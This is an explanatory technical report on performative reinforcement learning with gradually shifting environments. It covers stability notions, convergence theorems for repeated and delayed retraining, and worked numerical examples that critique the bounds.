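# Performative reinforcement learning when the environment responds gradually

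## The 2023 theory: policies that change their environment at once

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. Performative reinforcement learning deals with programs whose use changes the surroundings they learn from. The first theory of it, from 2023, assumed that this change happens at once. Ben Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues published *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), with Debmalya Mandal and Goran Radanovic as joint supervisors. The paper lets the surroundings change gradually, so that they depend on their own past as well as on the program, and adds a new training method for that case. Most of the paper's definitions, and a good part of its proofs, come from the 2023 theory.

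### Environments that answer back

The theory builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a recommender system, the state might be what a user has watched lately, the action is the next item to show, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

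A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a click ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 of a click now. A policy's return is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the MDP, here also called the environment, stays fixed while the learner learns. But users of a platform adapt to the policy they encounter. They may change what they click on when a recommendation policy changes, and they learn what is worth asking a chatbot. The model represents this adaptation as a change in the rewards and transition probabilities. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) makes the simplest assumption, that deploying a policy π immediately changes the environment to M(π), which has its own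 rewards and transition probabilities. A round is one deployment followed by one update of the environment. Retraining means computing a new policy from the environment or data seen so far.

A policy can now be best in two senses. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it produces. Once users have adapted to it, no other policy would get a higher return from those users as they now are. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return when each policy is judged in the environment it produces. Both notions come from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), who studied predictions that influence what they predict in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They valued stable models because retraining such a model returns the same model, so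 there is no need to keep updating it as the data shifts.

Mandal and colleagues use a one-state example to show that the two candidates can differ. The learner chooses between actions a and b, and θ is the probability of choosing a. Action a pays 1/2 − cθ and action b pays 1/2 + cθ, where c is a positive number below 1/4. As the learner chooses a more often, a pays less and b pays more.

With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, b gives a higher reward than a whenever θ is above zero, so the best response is always to play b, and only θ = 0 can be stable. At θ = 0, both actions give a reward of 0.5, and always playing b has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.0. If the learner instead plays a with probability θ = 0.25, a gives 0.45 and b gives 0.55. The average reward is then 0.525 and the return is 5.25, the highest for any θ. But this policy is not stable, because a learner that retrains on those rewards expects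 a return of 5.5 from always playing b. It switches to b and gets 5.0.

### Choosing visits instead of actions

It is not obvious that a stable policy always exists. The usual proof uses a fixed-point theorem that requires any average of two best responses to also be a best response. Policies don't always meet this requirement. Suppose one optimal policy always turns left and acts well there, but would act badly on the right, where it never goes. Another optimal policy does the same with left and right swapped. Their average visits both sides and acts badly half the time on each, so it is not a best response.

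Mandal and colleagues therefore have the learner choose an occupancy measure d, the discounted expected number of visits to each state-action pair. In the one-state example with θ = 1/4 there are 10 discounted visits in all, 2.5 to a and 7.5 to b, and the return is 2.5 × 0.45 + 7.5 × 0.55 = 5.25. The occupancy measure determines the policy: the probability of an action in a state is that pair's share of the visits to the state. (For a state without visits the convention is to pick actions uniformly.)

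In these terms the return is a plain weighted sum of rewards, linear in d. The constraints are linear as well. For every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P holds the transition probabilities, and the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a. In words, visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. The learner thus faces a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints, and any average of two solutions of a linear programme is also a solution. A stable occupancy measure then exists, provided that the environment does not respond to the policy in jumps.

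Whether retraining finds it is another matter. The solution of a linear programme can leap from one extreme to the other when the rewards shift slightly, and a leaping policy makes the environment leap too. Mandal and colleagues add a penalty on the squared size of the occupancy measure, so that the learner maximises

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)².

The regularisation strength is λ. The penalty favours spreading visits evenly over state-action pairs. It also ensures that each environment has exactly one best response, which changes smoothly with the environment.

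The one-state example shows what the penalty buys and what it costs. With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a short calculation gives the policy after each retraining as

next θ = 1/2 − 0.02 θ/λ,

or zero if that number is negative. At λ = 0.01, a learner that starts from θ = 0 jumps to 1/2, then back to 0, and so on for ever. At λ = 0.04 the distance to the resting point halves in each round, and θ settles at 1/3, with a return of 5.22. That this beats the unpenalised stable policy is luck, because the penalty happens to push the learner towards a. At λ = 1 convergence is almost immediate, but θ settles at 0.49 and the return drops to 5.02. A large λ makes the learner toss a coin, whatever the rewards are.

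### The convergence theorem

The theorem needs a limit on how strongly the environment responds. Mandal and colleagues assume that, if two occupancy measures lie a certain distance apart, the rewards that they bring about differ by at most ιᵣ times that distance, and the transition probabilities by at most ιₚ times it. (The 2023 paper writes these bounds with an epsilon.) Let S be the number of states. If

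λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ιᵣ + 5Sιₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

then retraining after every round converges to the stable occupancy measure of the penalised problem. Let μ be the right-hand side divided by λ, a number below 1. The learner is within a distance δ of the stable point after at most 2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ)))/(1 − μ) rounds, give or take rounding. With λ at twice the minimum, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that is 31 rounds. The λ that the theorem needs shrinks to zero as ιᵣ and ιₚ do, so an environment that hardly reacts needs hardly any penalty.

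The transition probabilities appear in the constraints, so the set of occupancy measures the learner can choose from changes with the environment. Last round's solution may therefore violate this round's constraints. This makes the proof harder than in performative prediction, where the data change but the set of available models stays fixed.

Mandal and colleagues get round this by moving to the dual problem, which replaces the choice of visits by a choice of prices, one number h(s) for each state. Any list of prices is allowable in any environment, so the moving constraints disappear, and the transition probabilities show up only in the function to minimise. The penalty makes that function strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature that never falls below a fixed amount), and so it has a single lowest point. There is one complication. The effect of a change in transition probabilities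 grows with the size of the prices, and prices can be arbitrarily large. The optimal ones cannot, however. Their norm is at most 3S/(1 − γ)², and a bound at the optimum is all that the argument requires. Similar environments therefore have similar optimal prices, and the formula

d(s, a) = [r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)] / λ

turns similar prices back into similar occupancy measures. Put together, each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point by the factor μ. The paper proves companion results for a learner that takes only a single gradient step per round and for one that sees a finite sample of data instead of the environment itself.

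The theorem gives a very conservative guide to choosing λ. In the one-state example, S is 1, ιₚ is 0 and ιᵣ is 0.02, so the condition requires λ above 4,800. Retraining converges for any λ above 0.02, and at 4,800 the learner chooses between actions almost uniformly at random. In the paper's grid-world simulations, retraining converged with λ as low as 1 when the response was smooth enough.

Mandal (2026), the theorem's first author, criticizes sensitivity conditions like the one it assumes. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* calls them strong and hard to verify, and points out that they can fail when the environment contains other agents, whose best responses may change abruptly. In that paper, the learner draws its policy at random from a mixture, and Mandal shows that a weaker, local kind of stability then needs no assumption about the environment. Mandal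 also constructs an environment in which every mixture falls short of full stability by a fixed margin, so full stability does need an assumption.

### Is stability the right goal?

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, object that this work aims for stability, which matters less than return. A stable policy can fall short of the best available return by a fixed amount, as "always b" does. In supervised prediction, a stable model can even have the highest loss of all models once the data have responded, according to an earlier proof cited in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

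The 2023 paper gives a partial answer by showing that, for a suitable λ, the gap between the return that retraining reaches and the optimal return vanishes as the environment's sensitivity goes to zero. But the bound on this gap contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)^(14/3). At γ = 0.9 this factor is about 46,000, while a policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of only 10, so the bound is informative only when the environment responds very weakly.

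Chen and Huang also ran a simulation with 5 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, in which the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy gives to it. They started from the uniform policy. In the environment this policy produces, every action has a reward of 1/4 and leads to each state equally often, so no policy has a higher return than another, and their regulariser, a bonus for randomness, makes the uniform policy the best one. The uniform policy was therefore already stable, and repeated retraining stayed there for the whole run while their own method improved. Without the bonus, the uniform policy has a return of 5, and a policy that always takes the same action would have a return of 20. The simulation shows that retraining cannot leave a poor stable policy, but it doesn't show how often retraining ends up in one, since this run began there.

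Chen and Huang's method nudges the current policy in random directions, evaluates each nudged policy in the environment that policy produces, and moves towards the better ones. It provably gets arbitrarily close to the optimum of the regularised objective if the regulariser is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Retraining needs a similar condition. The new drawback is the number of evaluations, which was about 800,000 in the small simulation, with 1,000 pairs of nudged policies at each of 401 steps. On a real platform, each evaluation would mean trying a policy on users and waiting for their reaction.

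In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) add two terms to the usual gradient of the return to account for how the rewards and transition probabilities change with the policy. The method assumes that the learner can estimate those changes. In their grid-world tests it reached a return of about 18, while the 2023 retraining method stayed near 0. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Even in its most favourable case, it allows a shortfall of Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest possible reward, and no policy's return can exceed that amount.

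Optimality itself may also be a questionable target. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) observes that a predictor can do well by learning what people are like or by steering them towards behaviour that improves its performance. The optimal policy in the one-state example steers by playing a, the worse action, a quarter of the time, which raises the reward for b. A recommender system would do the same by showing people things in order to change them, and its operator might reasonably prefer a policy that is merely the best response to its users. Stability is a defensible target for this reason, not because it comes close to the highest return.

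### An environment without memory

Both the 2023 theorem and the methods for optimal policies also make the simplifying assumption that the environment M(π) depends only on the policy now in use. If a platform brought back last year's policy, its users would behave in the next round as they did under that policy last year, whatever the platform had deployed in between. Rank and colleagues drop this assumption because users learn, and so take several rounds to adapt to a change in the platform.

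## The model: an environment that remembers

In the model of Rank and colleagues, each round starts from the environment that the previous round left behind, with transition probabilities Pₜ₋₁ and rewards rₜ₋₁. The learner deploys a policy πₜ, and two response maps, F and G, produce the environment of the new round:

Pₜ = F(πₜ, Pₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

rₜ = G(πₜ, Pₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The maps stay the same throughout. The learner sees only the environments that the maps have produced so far, or samples from those environments, so it always trains on an environment that is at least one round out of date. As in the 2023 theory, it chooses an occupancy measure d and derives the policy from it. But it computes d with the old transition probabilities, so d only identifies the policy, and the actual visit frequencies in the new environment will differ somewhat from d.

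The idea comes from supervised prediction. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) let the next data distribution depend on both the current distribution and the model in use. Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants. Applicants adjust their finances in response to the bank's criteria, but how they adjust depends on their existing finances, and some groups hear of new criteria later than others. The pool of applicants can therefore keep changing while the scoring rule stays the same.

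Rank and colleagues replace the data distribution with the transition probabilities and rewards. Past policies can then affect the future only through the current values of these two. If two populations of users behave alike today, they must also behave alike tomorrow under the same policy, even if one has put up with a bad policy for a year and the other has just arrived.

### Two bounds on the response

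The distance between two environments is the distance between their transition probabilities plus the distance between their rewards. The sensitivity assumption covers any two occupancy measures d and d′ and any two previous environments M and M′:

distance(next, next′) ≤ ι ‖d − d′‖ + ε distance(M, M′),

with ι and ε both below 1. (The paper splits ι into two constants and ε into four, to separate the effects on transitions from those on rewards.) The first constant limits how much difference a change of policy can make within one round. The second limits how much of an old difference survives the round. If ε is 0.9 and two populations with different pasts face the same policy, at least a tenth of the difference between them disappears in each round.

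Because d counts visits, changing the policy in a rarely visited state barely changes d, so the assumption lets the environment respond only slightly. This is reasonable if users never notice the change, but less reasonable if a chatbot changes its answer to a rare but alarming question, because the answer may put off many people who never asked the question.

When ε = 0, the bound no longer depends on the previous environment, and the model reduces to the 2023 one. The environment then reacts to each policy as if it were the first, which is how *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard supervised setting. The match is inexact in two small ways. First, the 2023 theorem has no upper limit on ι, because a large enough λ compensates for any value. Second, the main text of the gradual paper assumes for simplicity that ι ≤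 ε, so at ε = 0 the environment would not react at all. The general theorems in the appendix do not make this assumption.

### Where a fixed policy leads

Suppose the learner deploys the same policy forever in two copies of the environment that start in different states. The ι term vanishes because the policy is the same in both, and each round multiplies the distance between the copies by at most ε. After t rounds, at most a fraction εᵗ of the initial distance remains. The distance falls below 1% of its initial value within 7 rounds at ε = 0.5, 44 at ε = 0.9 and 459 at ε = 0.99.

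The same argument applies to one copy of the environment at consecutive steps. Each change is at most ε times the one before it, so the total of the remaining changes shrinks toward zero and the environment approaches a limit. This limit depends on the policy but not on the starting environment. A policy is now performatively stable if it is the best response to its own limiting environment, in which users have fully adapted to it.

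If ε is not below 1, this can fail. Brown and colleagues point out that the data may then alternate for ever between two distributions under a single model. The long-run environment may also depend on what happened before. If some users quit a platform for good after a bad policy, a later policy that drives nobody away will not bring them back. The assumption rules out such irreversible changes.

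It also rules out some harmless cases. In another example from Brown and colleagues, the first of k groups responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Any difference in the first group's behaviour passes in full to the second group in the next round, so one round does not necessarily bring two histories closer together. But after k rounds under the same model, every group is responding to that model and the difference is gone.

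How much can the limiting environment differ between two policies? Let D be the distance between their occupancy measures and L the distance between their limiting environments. One more round leaves each limiting environment as it is, so the sensitivity assumption gives

L ≤ ιD + εL, and therefore L ≤ ι/(1 − ε) · D.

With ι = 0.1 and ε = 0.9, the long-run sensitivity ι/(1 − ε) is 1, ten times the bound for a single round. The inequality also implies that a stable occupancy measure exists, because the 2023 existence proof relies on an environment that changes continuously with d, and the limiting environment does. If the learner could wait for the limit before every retraining, the 2023 model would apply, with ι/(1 − ε) in place of ι.

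A small example from Brown and colleagues shows why long-run sensitivity matters. A learner predicts a number θ, which affects the outcome y, and retraining sets the next prediction equal to the last outcome. If the outcome is 1 + aθ, with no memory, retraining converges for any positive a below 1. If the outcome is 1 + aθ + a times the previous outcome, retraining converges only for a below 1/2, which is when the long-run sensitivity, a/(1 − a), is below 1. At a = 0.6, raising θ by one unit raises the outcome by 0.6 within a round but by 1.5 in the long run, and retraining makes the predictions grow without limit.

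### A population that adapts slowly

Rank and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a population of users. In each round a share w of them adopts its full response to the policy now in use, and the rest stay as they were. Write P*(π) for the transition probabilities once everyone has responded to π, and keep the rewards fixed. Then

Pₜ = (1 − w) Pₜ₋₁ + w P*(πₜ).

After many policy changes, the environment is a blend of responses, with weight w on the response to the current policy, w(1 − w) on the response to the previous one, w(1 − w)² on the response to the one before that, and so on. When w = 1, everyone responds to the current policy immediately.

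The previous environment enters with weight 1 − w, so ε = 1 − w. For ι, suppose that no single probability in P* changes by more than c‖d − d′‖. With S states and A actions there are S²A such probabilities, and the square root of the sum of their squared changes is at most cS√A · ‖d − d′‖. Only the share w responds in a given round, so ι = w · cS√A. The long-run sensitivity is

ι/(1 − ε) = (w · cS√A)/w = cS√A,

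and w has cancelled out.

Suppose a new policy would eventually raise the chance that a viewer starts another video from 0.50 to 0.70. If half of the users respond in each round, the chance is 0.60 after one round and 0.698 after seven. If a tenth respond in each round, it is 0.52 after one round and reaches 0.698 only after 44. Slower adaptation delays the change without reducing its eventual size. In the slower case, an operator that measured the effect after one round would see only a tenth of it.

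We can therefore infer little about the users from the condition that ι is below 1. A platform that switches from weekly to daily rounds lowers w, and ι with it, even though its users react to its policies as strongly as before. The ratio ι/(1 − ε) reflects how strongly they eventually react.

The formula simplifies by treating the population as one averaged user. A real user has either adapted or not, and then passes through many states in a row. If adapted users gather in certain states, the data from those states will over-represent them. The averaging is exact only if every step comes from a freshly drawn user.

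### Can anyone check the assumption?

In the population example, an operator could estimate w by holding the policy fixed, since each change in the environment is then 1 − w times the previous one. But the general assumption covers every pair of policies and every pair of past environments, most of which no operator will see, so data can refute it but not confirm it. Mandal's complaint that sensitivity conditions are hard to verify applies more strongly here than to the 2023 theory, because there are now two bounds to check.

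Some responses violate this condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome a great deal. Gradual adaptation makes the jump smaller but does not remove it. If P* jumps, the environment still jumps by a share w of that amount, so no finite ι satisfies the condition.

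A gradual response can reduce the swings when no prediction is stable. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most 1/2, and 0 when it is higher. If everyone responds at once, retraining swings between 0 and 1 forever. If only a tenth of the population responds in each round, and the learner predicts the latest average outcome, the prediction still never settles, but it soon stays between 0.45 and 0.55, so the swings are a tenth as large.

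Mandal points out that other agents can also cause jumps. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 theory to several learners in games where a single function tracks what each learner gains by changing its policy, but it still assumes that the environment responds instantly and that its sensitivity is bounded.

### Stability without the assumption

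Mandal's alternative is a mixture of policies. The learner draws a new policy for each episode, and the environment responds to the one drawn. A mixture is fully, or globally, stable if no fixed alternative policy would have a higher average return in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability uses a weaker comparison. It adds up the alternative policy's advantage state by state, but weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, so it undercounts gains in states that only the alternative policy would often reach.

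The difference shows in the environment that Mandal built to have no globally stable mixture. The learner must survive a chain of steps, say ten, to earn any reward. One of two actions is safe at every step, and the other ends the run with probability 0.2 each time it is taken. The environment chooses the safe action that gives the deployed policy the worse chance of survival. Suppose the learner deploys an even mixture of two policies that both choose almost at random, one leaning slightly towards each action. The mixture survives with probability of about 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Switching actions at a single step gains nothing on average, because each action is safe half of the time, so the mixture is almost exactly locally stable. But a policy that always takes the first action survives for certain in half of the environments and with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, in the others. Its average survival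 probability is 0.55, so the mixture is not globally stable.

The assumption-free guarantee of local stability requires many rounds. With 20 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the bound on the local gap falls to 1 only after about 139,000 rounds. For comparison, the highest possible return is 10.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay within some distance b of a fixed reference. They may change abruptly within that range, and rewards may change in any way. The global gap then falls to at most γb/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 900b, which is informative only if the transition probabilities hardly change (b below about 0.011).

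All of this applies to an environment that responds at once. Mandal calls the gradual model complementary and leaves open how to extend the mixtures to it. One obstacle is that the sampling version of the method draws new runs from the environment that a policy has produced, and a gradually shifting environment may have changed by then.

In supervised prediction, Farina and Perdomo avoid both restrictions. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight on the same data. This holds whatever data arrive, so the data may depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models. The guarantee is weaker than a bound on ε because the data and models may never settle, and the comparison ignores how the data would have differed if the fixed model had been deployed throughout.

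The argument does not carry over to reinforcement learning. A data set can be used to score any predictor, even one that nobody deployed, but a different policy would have visited different states. Mandal cites earlier hardness results for learning to perform as well as the best fixed policy while the transition probabilities keep changing.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses the other restriction, that the response be weak. Suppose the time people spend watching a video equals a fixed signal, such as its quality, plus β times the platform's prediction. Plain retraining converges only if β lies between −1 and 1. With a penalty of weight δ on squared predictions, it converges whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. At β = 3 and δ = 6, each retraining multiplies the distance to the resting point by 3/7, and the predictions settle at a quarter of the signal.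 These predictions are inaccurate, but they still rank the videos correctly.

The penalty plays the same role as λ does for policies, and it can overcome an influence of any strength. But the proof assumes that the best prediction is a fixed signal plus a linear response to the deployed prediction, and transition probabilities that shift with a policy do not generally fit that form. Hardt also lets the signal and β vary from round to round, and shows that retraining still converges if both settle and the penalty is large enough. However, Hardt takes these variations as given rather than deriving them from users' gradual adaptation to earlier predictions.

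## Retraining every round, or waiting first

When users need several rounds to adapt to a policy, a learner can retrain after every round, which is called repeated retraining (RR), or keep the policy in place until users have almost finished adapting. The second method, delayed repeated retraining (DRR), deploys one policy for k rounds and then retrains on the environment of the last round only. Rank and colleagues took DRR from Brown and colleagues and analysed both methods for reinforcement learning policies. Their first theorems assume that the learner sees the environment after each round without sampling error.

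A one-number example, adapted from Brown and colleagues, shows what waiting costs and saves. The environment is a number x, the policy is a number θ, and the best response to x is θ = x. In each round

xₜ = 1 + ε xₜ₋₁ + ι θₜ.

With ε = 0.9 and ι = 0.05, the stable point is 20. RR sets θ to the latest x, so each round multiplies the distance from 20 by 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Reducing that distance a hundredfold takes 90 rounds, with one retraining in each.

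Under DRR, θ stays fixed between retrainings while x moves towards 10 + 0.5θ. If θ is one unit too high, x ends up half a unit too high, so a learner that let x settle fully before retraining would halve its error each time. If the learner retrains every 20 rounds instead, x still has 12% of the way to go, and each retraining shrinks the error to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56 of its previous size. A hundredfold reduction then takes 8 retrainings over 160 rounds.

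| Rounds per policy (k) | Retrainings | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (RR) | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 21 | 105 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 32 | 7 | 224 |

Waiting longer than 32 rounds saves nothing more, because even an infinite wait only halves the error.

The results differ if users push back against the policy. With a weight of −0.15 on θ, the stable point moves to 4, and RR multiplies the error by 0.75 each round and needs 17 rounds. With k = 5, the error nearly vanishes at the first retraining, and the learner finishes after 2 retrainings and 10 rounds. But with k = 20, the method diverges. A policy that is one unit too high eventually pushes x down by 1.5 units, and most of that drop has occurred after 20 rounds, so each retraining makes the error about 1.2 times as large, with the opposite sign. RR converges because it corrects the policy before x falls that far. The sensitivity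 assumption bounds the size of the response but not its direction, so a general theorem has to allow for both cases.

### Rounds or retrainings?

Brown and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with 18,357 credit records. Three groups of loan applicants responded with different delays, and the delayed method waited three rounds so that all of them could catch up. RR needed fewer rounds at every strength of response they tried, but the delayed method needed fewer retrainings at the two weaker strengths. At those strengths, both methods reached high accuracy long before the scoring rule settled, so a bank that cares mainly about accuracy would see little difference.

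Which count matters depends on what limits the learner. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that the limit is often how many new models it can deploy. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For supervised prediction with an instant response, their method finds a stable mixture of models whatever form the response takes. The number of deployments grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, and roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters. If the response were gradual, a learner would presumably have to hold each of those models until the data settled, as DRR does.

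### The guarantee for repeated retraining

Both theorems need to know how far the best response moves when the environment does. Rank and colleagues adapt the 2023 argument about prices to show that, if two environments differ by p in their transition probabilities and by r in their rewards, their best responses differ by at most (βp + αr)/λ, where

α = √3 + √7 S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)²,

β = (4√7 γ + 3√6) S/(1 − γ)² + 18√7 γ S^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴.

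A stronger penalty makes the best response change less when the environment changes, because λ divides both terms. The last line of the paper's derivation drops a factor of 4 in α, but this is harmless at γ = 0.9, where β is far larger.

With a single ε for transitions and rewards, and β as the larger constant, the theorem for RR requires

λ > β/(1 − ε).

RR is then within δ of the stable occupancy measure after at most ln(Z/δ)/ln(1/q) + 1 rounds. Here Z is the sum of the policy's and the environment's initial distances from their stable values, and q is the larger of ι and ε + β/λ.

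The proof treats the policy and the environment as a single point and compares two such points before and after one round. At most a fraction ε of the old difference in environments remains in the new environments, and at most a fraction β/λ of it carries over to the new policies. The old difference in policies contributes at most a fraction ι. At most a fraction q of any starting difference therefore remains after a round, so repeated rounds converge from every starting point to the same fixed point, the stable policy together with its limiting environment.

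This argument contains a small error. The map in the proof has the environment respond to the previous policy, but in RR the learner has already replaced that policy. The theorem still holds, by the more direct argument given below.

### The guarantee for delayed retraining

For DRR the condition is

λ > 2ιβ/(1 − ε),

and the number of retrainings needed is at most the logarithm of (initial distance)/δ, divided by the logarithm of λ(1 − ε)/(2ιβ). The proof has two steps, one for the wait and one for the retraining.

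Let J be the largest change that the environment can make in one round. After k rounds under one policy, the environment is within εᵏJ/(1 − ε) of its limit. Rank and colleagues choose

k = ln(J/(δι)) / ln(1/ε),

which brings this remainder down to ιδ/(1 − ε). The limiting environment itself differs from the stable one by at most ι/(1 − ε) times the current policy's error. Retraining multiplies the sum of the two by at most β/λ, so

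next error ≤ (β/λ) · ι/(1 − ε) · (δ + current error).

While the current error exceeds δ, the bracket is less than twice that error, and the condition on λ makes the error shrink. Once the error falls below δ, the same inequality keeps it below δ.

Oddly, k grows as ι falls, so a learner whose policy hardly affects its users has to wait longest. This is because a small ι permits a small λ, and with a weak penalty the best response reacts strongly to any unfinished adaptation. A larger λ allows a shorter wait. The formula also sets k for the worst jump J at every retraining. In the version by Brown and colleagues, the learner measures the first change after each new model and sets the wait accordingly, so the waits get shorter as the models settle.

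With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.9, ι = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, k is about 98 if J is as large as possible. For the values of λ that Rank and colleagues use in their summary, the theorems then guarantee that RR converges within about 160 rounds, and that DRR converges within 8 retrainings but nearly 800 rounds. As in the one-number example, waiting reduces the number of retrainings but takes more rounds.

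### Does waiting permit a weaker penalty?

Rank and colleagues see a second advantage in DRR. Its minimum λ goes to zero as ι does, while the minimum for RR stays at β/(1 − ε) however little the environment reacts. DRR's condition therefore has the same form as the 2023 one, with the long-run sensitivity ι/(1 − ε) replacing the instant sensitivity. The constants are also similar. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0, the leading term is about 86 ι S^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴ for DRR, compared with 60 ιₚ S^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴ in the theorem of Mandal and colleagues.

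The difference between RR and DRR comes from the proof. If ι is zero, the environment settles regardless of what the learner does, so RR must converge for any positive λ. The theorem still requires λ to be above β/(1 − ε).

A shorter argument from the same lemma removes the discrepancy. Suppose the environment is at distance E from the stable one. The policy trained on it is off by at most βE/λ, so after the next round the environment is off by at most

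εE + ιβE/λ.

This is smaller than E whenever λ > ιβ/(1 − ε), which is half the lower bound on λ that the theorem for DRR requires. The paper does not state this result, but it follows in one line from the paper's lemma and the sensitivity assumption. The longer proof loses the factor ι because it treats the policy's error as independent of the environment's, although under RR the latest environment fully determines the next policy.

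Brown and colleagues' theorems for supervised prediction follow the same pattern. Let ρ be the most that the trained model can move per unit of change in the data. Their condition for RR amounts to ρε/(1 − ε) < 1, and the one for the delayed method is ρε/(1 − ε) < 1/2. So when the environment is known exactly, the advantage of waiting is fewer retrainings, not a smaller λ.

Rank and colleagues add the distinction between ι and ε. Brown and colleagues use one constant for both, which makes slow adaptation look like strong adaptation. In the one-number example with weights 0.9 and 0.05, a single constant would have to be at least 0.9. The implied long-run sensitivity would then be 9 instead of 0.5, and Brown and colleagues' theorem, which needs a constant below 1/2 here, would not apply, although RR converges. This problem gets worse as adaptation slows, because ε approaches 1 while the ratio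 ι/(1 − ε) stays the same, as in the population example.

### The price of the penalty

The return lost to the penalty is easy to bound. The stable occupancy measure maximises return minus penalty in its own environment, so its return can fall short of the best return there by at most the penalty on the best alternative. Total visits are 1/(1 − γ), their squared size is at most 1/(1 − γ)², and the shortfall is therefore at most

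λ / (2(1 − γ)²).

This compares policies within the stable environment. It does not measure the distance to a performatively optimal policy.

At γ = 0.9 the bound is 50λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 10, so the bound is informative only for λ below 0.2. With 10 states, the paper's formula gives a β of about 1.4 × 10⁸. At ε = 0.9 and ι = 0.05, the theorems require a λ above 1.4 × 10⁹ for RR and above 1.4 × 10⁸ for DRR. DRR's threshold falls below 0.2 only if the long-run sensitivity is under about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Taken literally, the theorems guarantee convergence only when the rewards barely affect the policy or the users barely respond to it. The paper does not evaluate its formulas, so these figures were calculated from them for this report.

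The conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. They are far too strict when only the rewards respond and the transition probabilities stay fixed. The best response is then the point in a fixed convex set nearest to r/λ, where r is the list of rewards. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so the constant α can be 1 for any number of states. The paper's formula gives an α of about 8,400 for 10 states. With α = 1, RR converges by the shorter argument whenever λ > ι/(1 − ε). This is exactly the true threshold in the one-state example from the 2023 theory, where ι is 0.02 and ε is 0.

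With this better constant, the error bound is informative for any long-run sensitivity below 0.2, a much more plausible requirement. The problem comes from the transition probabilities and the constraints that change with them. It is unclear how much of β reflects a real difficulty there and how much comes from the proof technique.

Any method that looks for a single stable solution probably needs some limit on how strongly the environment responds. In supervised prediction, plain retraining contracts if the product of the data's sensitivity and the trained model's responsiveness is below 1. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding a single stable model is computationally intractable in the worst case once this product exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. They also show that their method finds one when the product is exactly 1, where the usual retraining proof gives no guarantee.

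### Features in place of states

Since β grows with S^(5/2), the guarantees are impractical for a system with millions of states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) gives guarantees that depend on the number of features instead of the number of states, for an environment that responds instantly. In a linear MDP, D known features describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. A new policy changes the weights. The penalty applies to the squared size of the features summed over all visits, instead of to the visits themselves.

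Retraining then converges if λ exceeds

25 (ι_θ + aγ√D ι_μ) / (8√κ), with a = √m / (√A (1 − γ)),

where ι_θ and ι_μ bound the response of the reward weights and the transition weights, and A is the number of actions. The constant m bounds how large the features are over all state-action pairs together (it is the largest eigenvalue of their matrix of products). The constant κ measures how well feature totals distinguish one occupancy measure from another. There is also a ceiling on ι_μ, which no choice of λ can lift.

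The number of states no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects the two constants. If every feature vector has length 1, m is at least SA/D, so it grows with the number of states when D stays fixed. Requiring κ to be positive is even more restrictive. Even in an environment that never changes, occupancy measures can vary in S(A − 1) independent directions if every state is reachable. D feature totals can distinguish all of these measures only if D is at least S(A − 1), which with two actions means at least as many features as states. Mandal and Radanovic point out that, unless κ is positive, retraining may settle on an occupancy measure that differs from the stable one but has the same feature totals.

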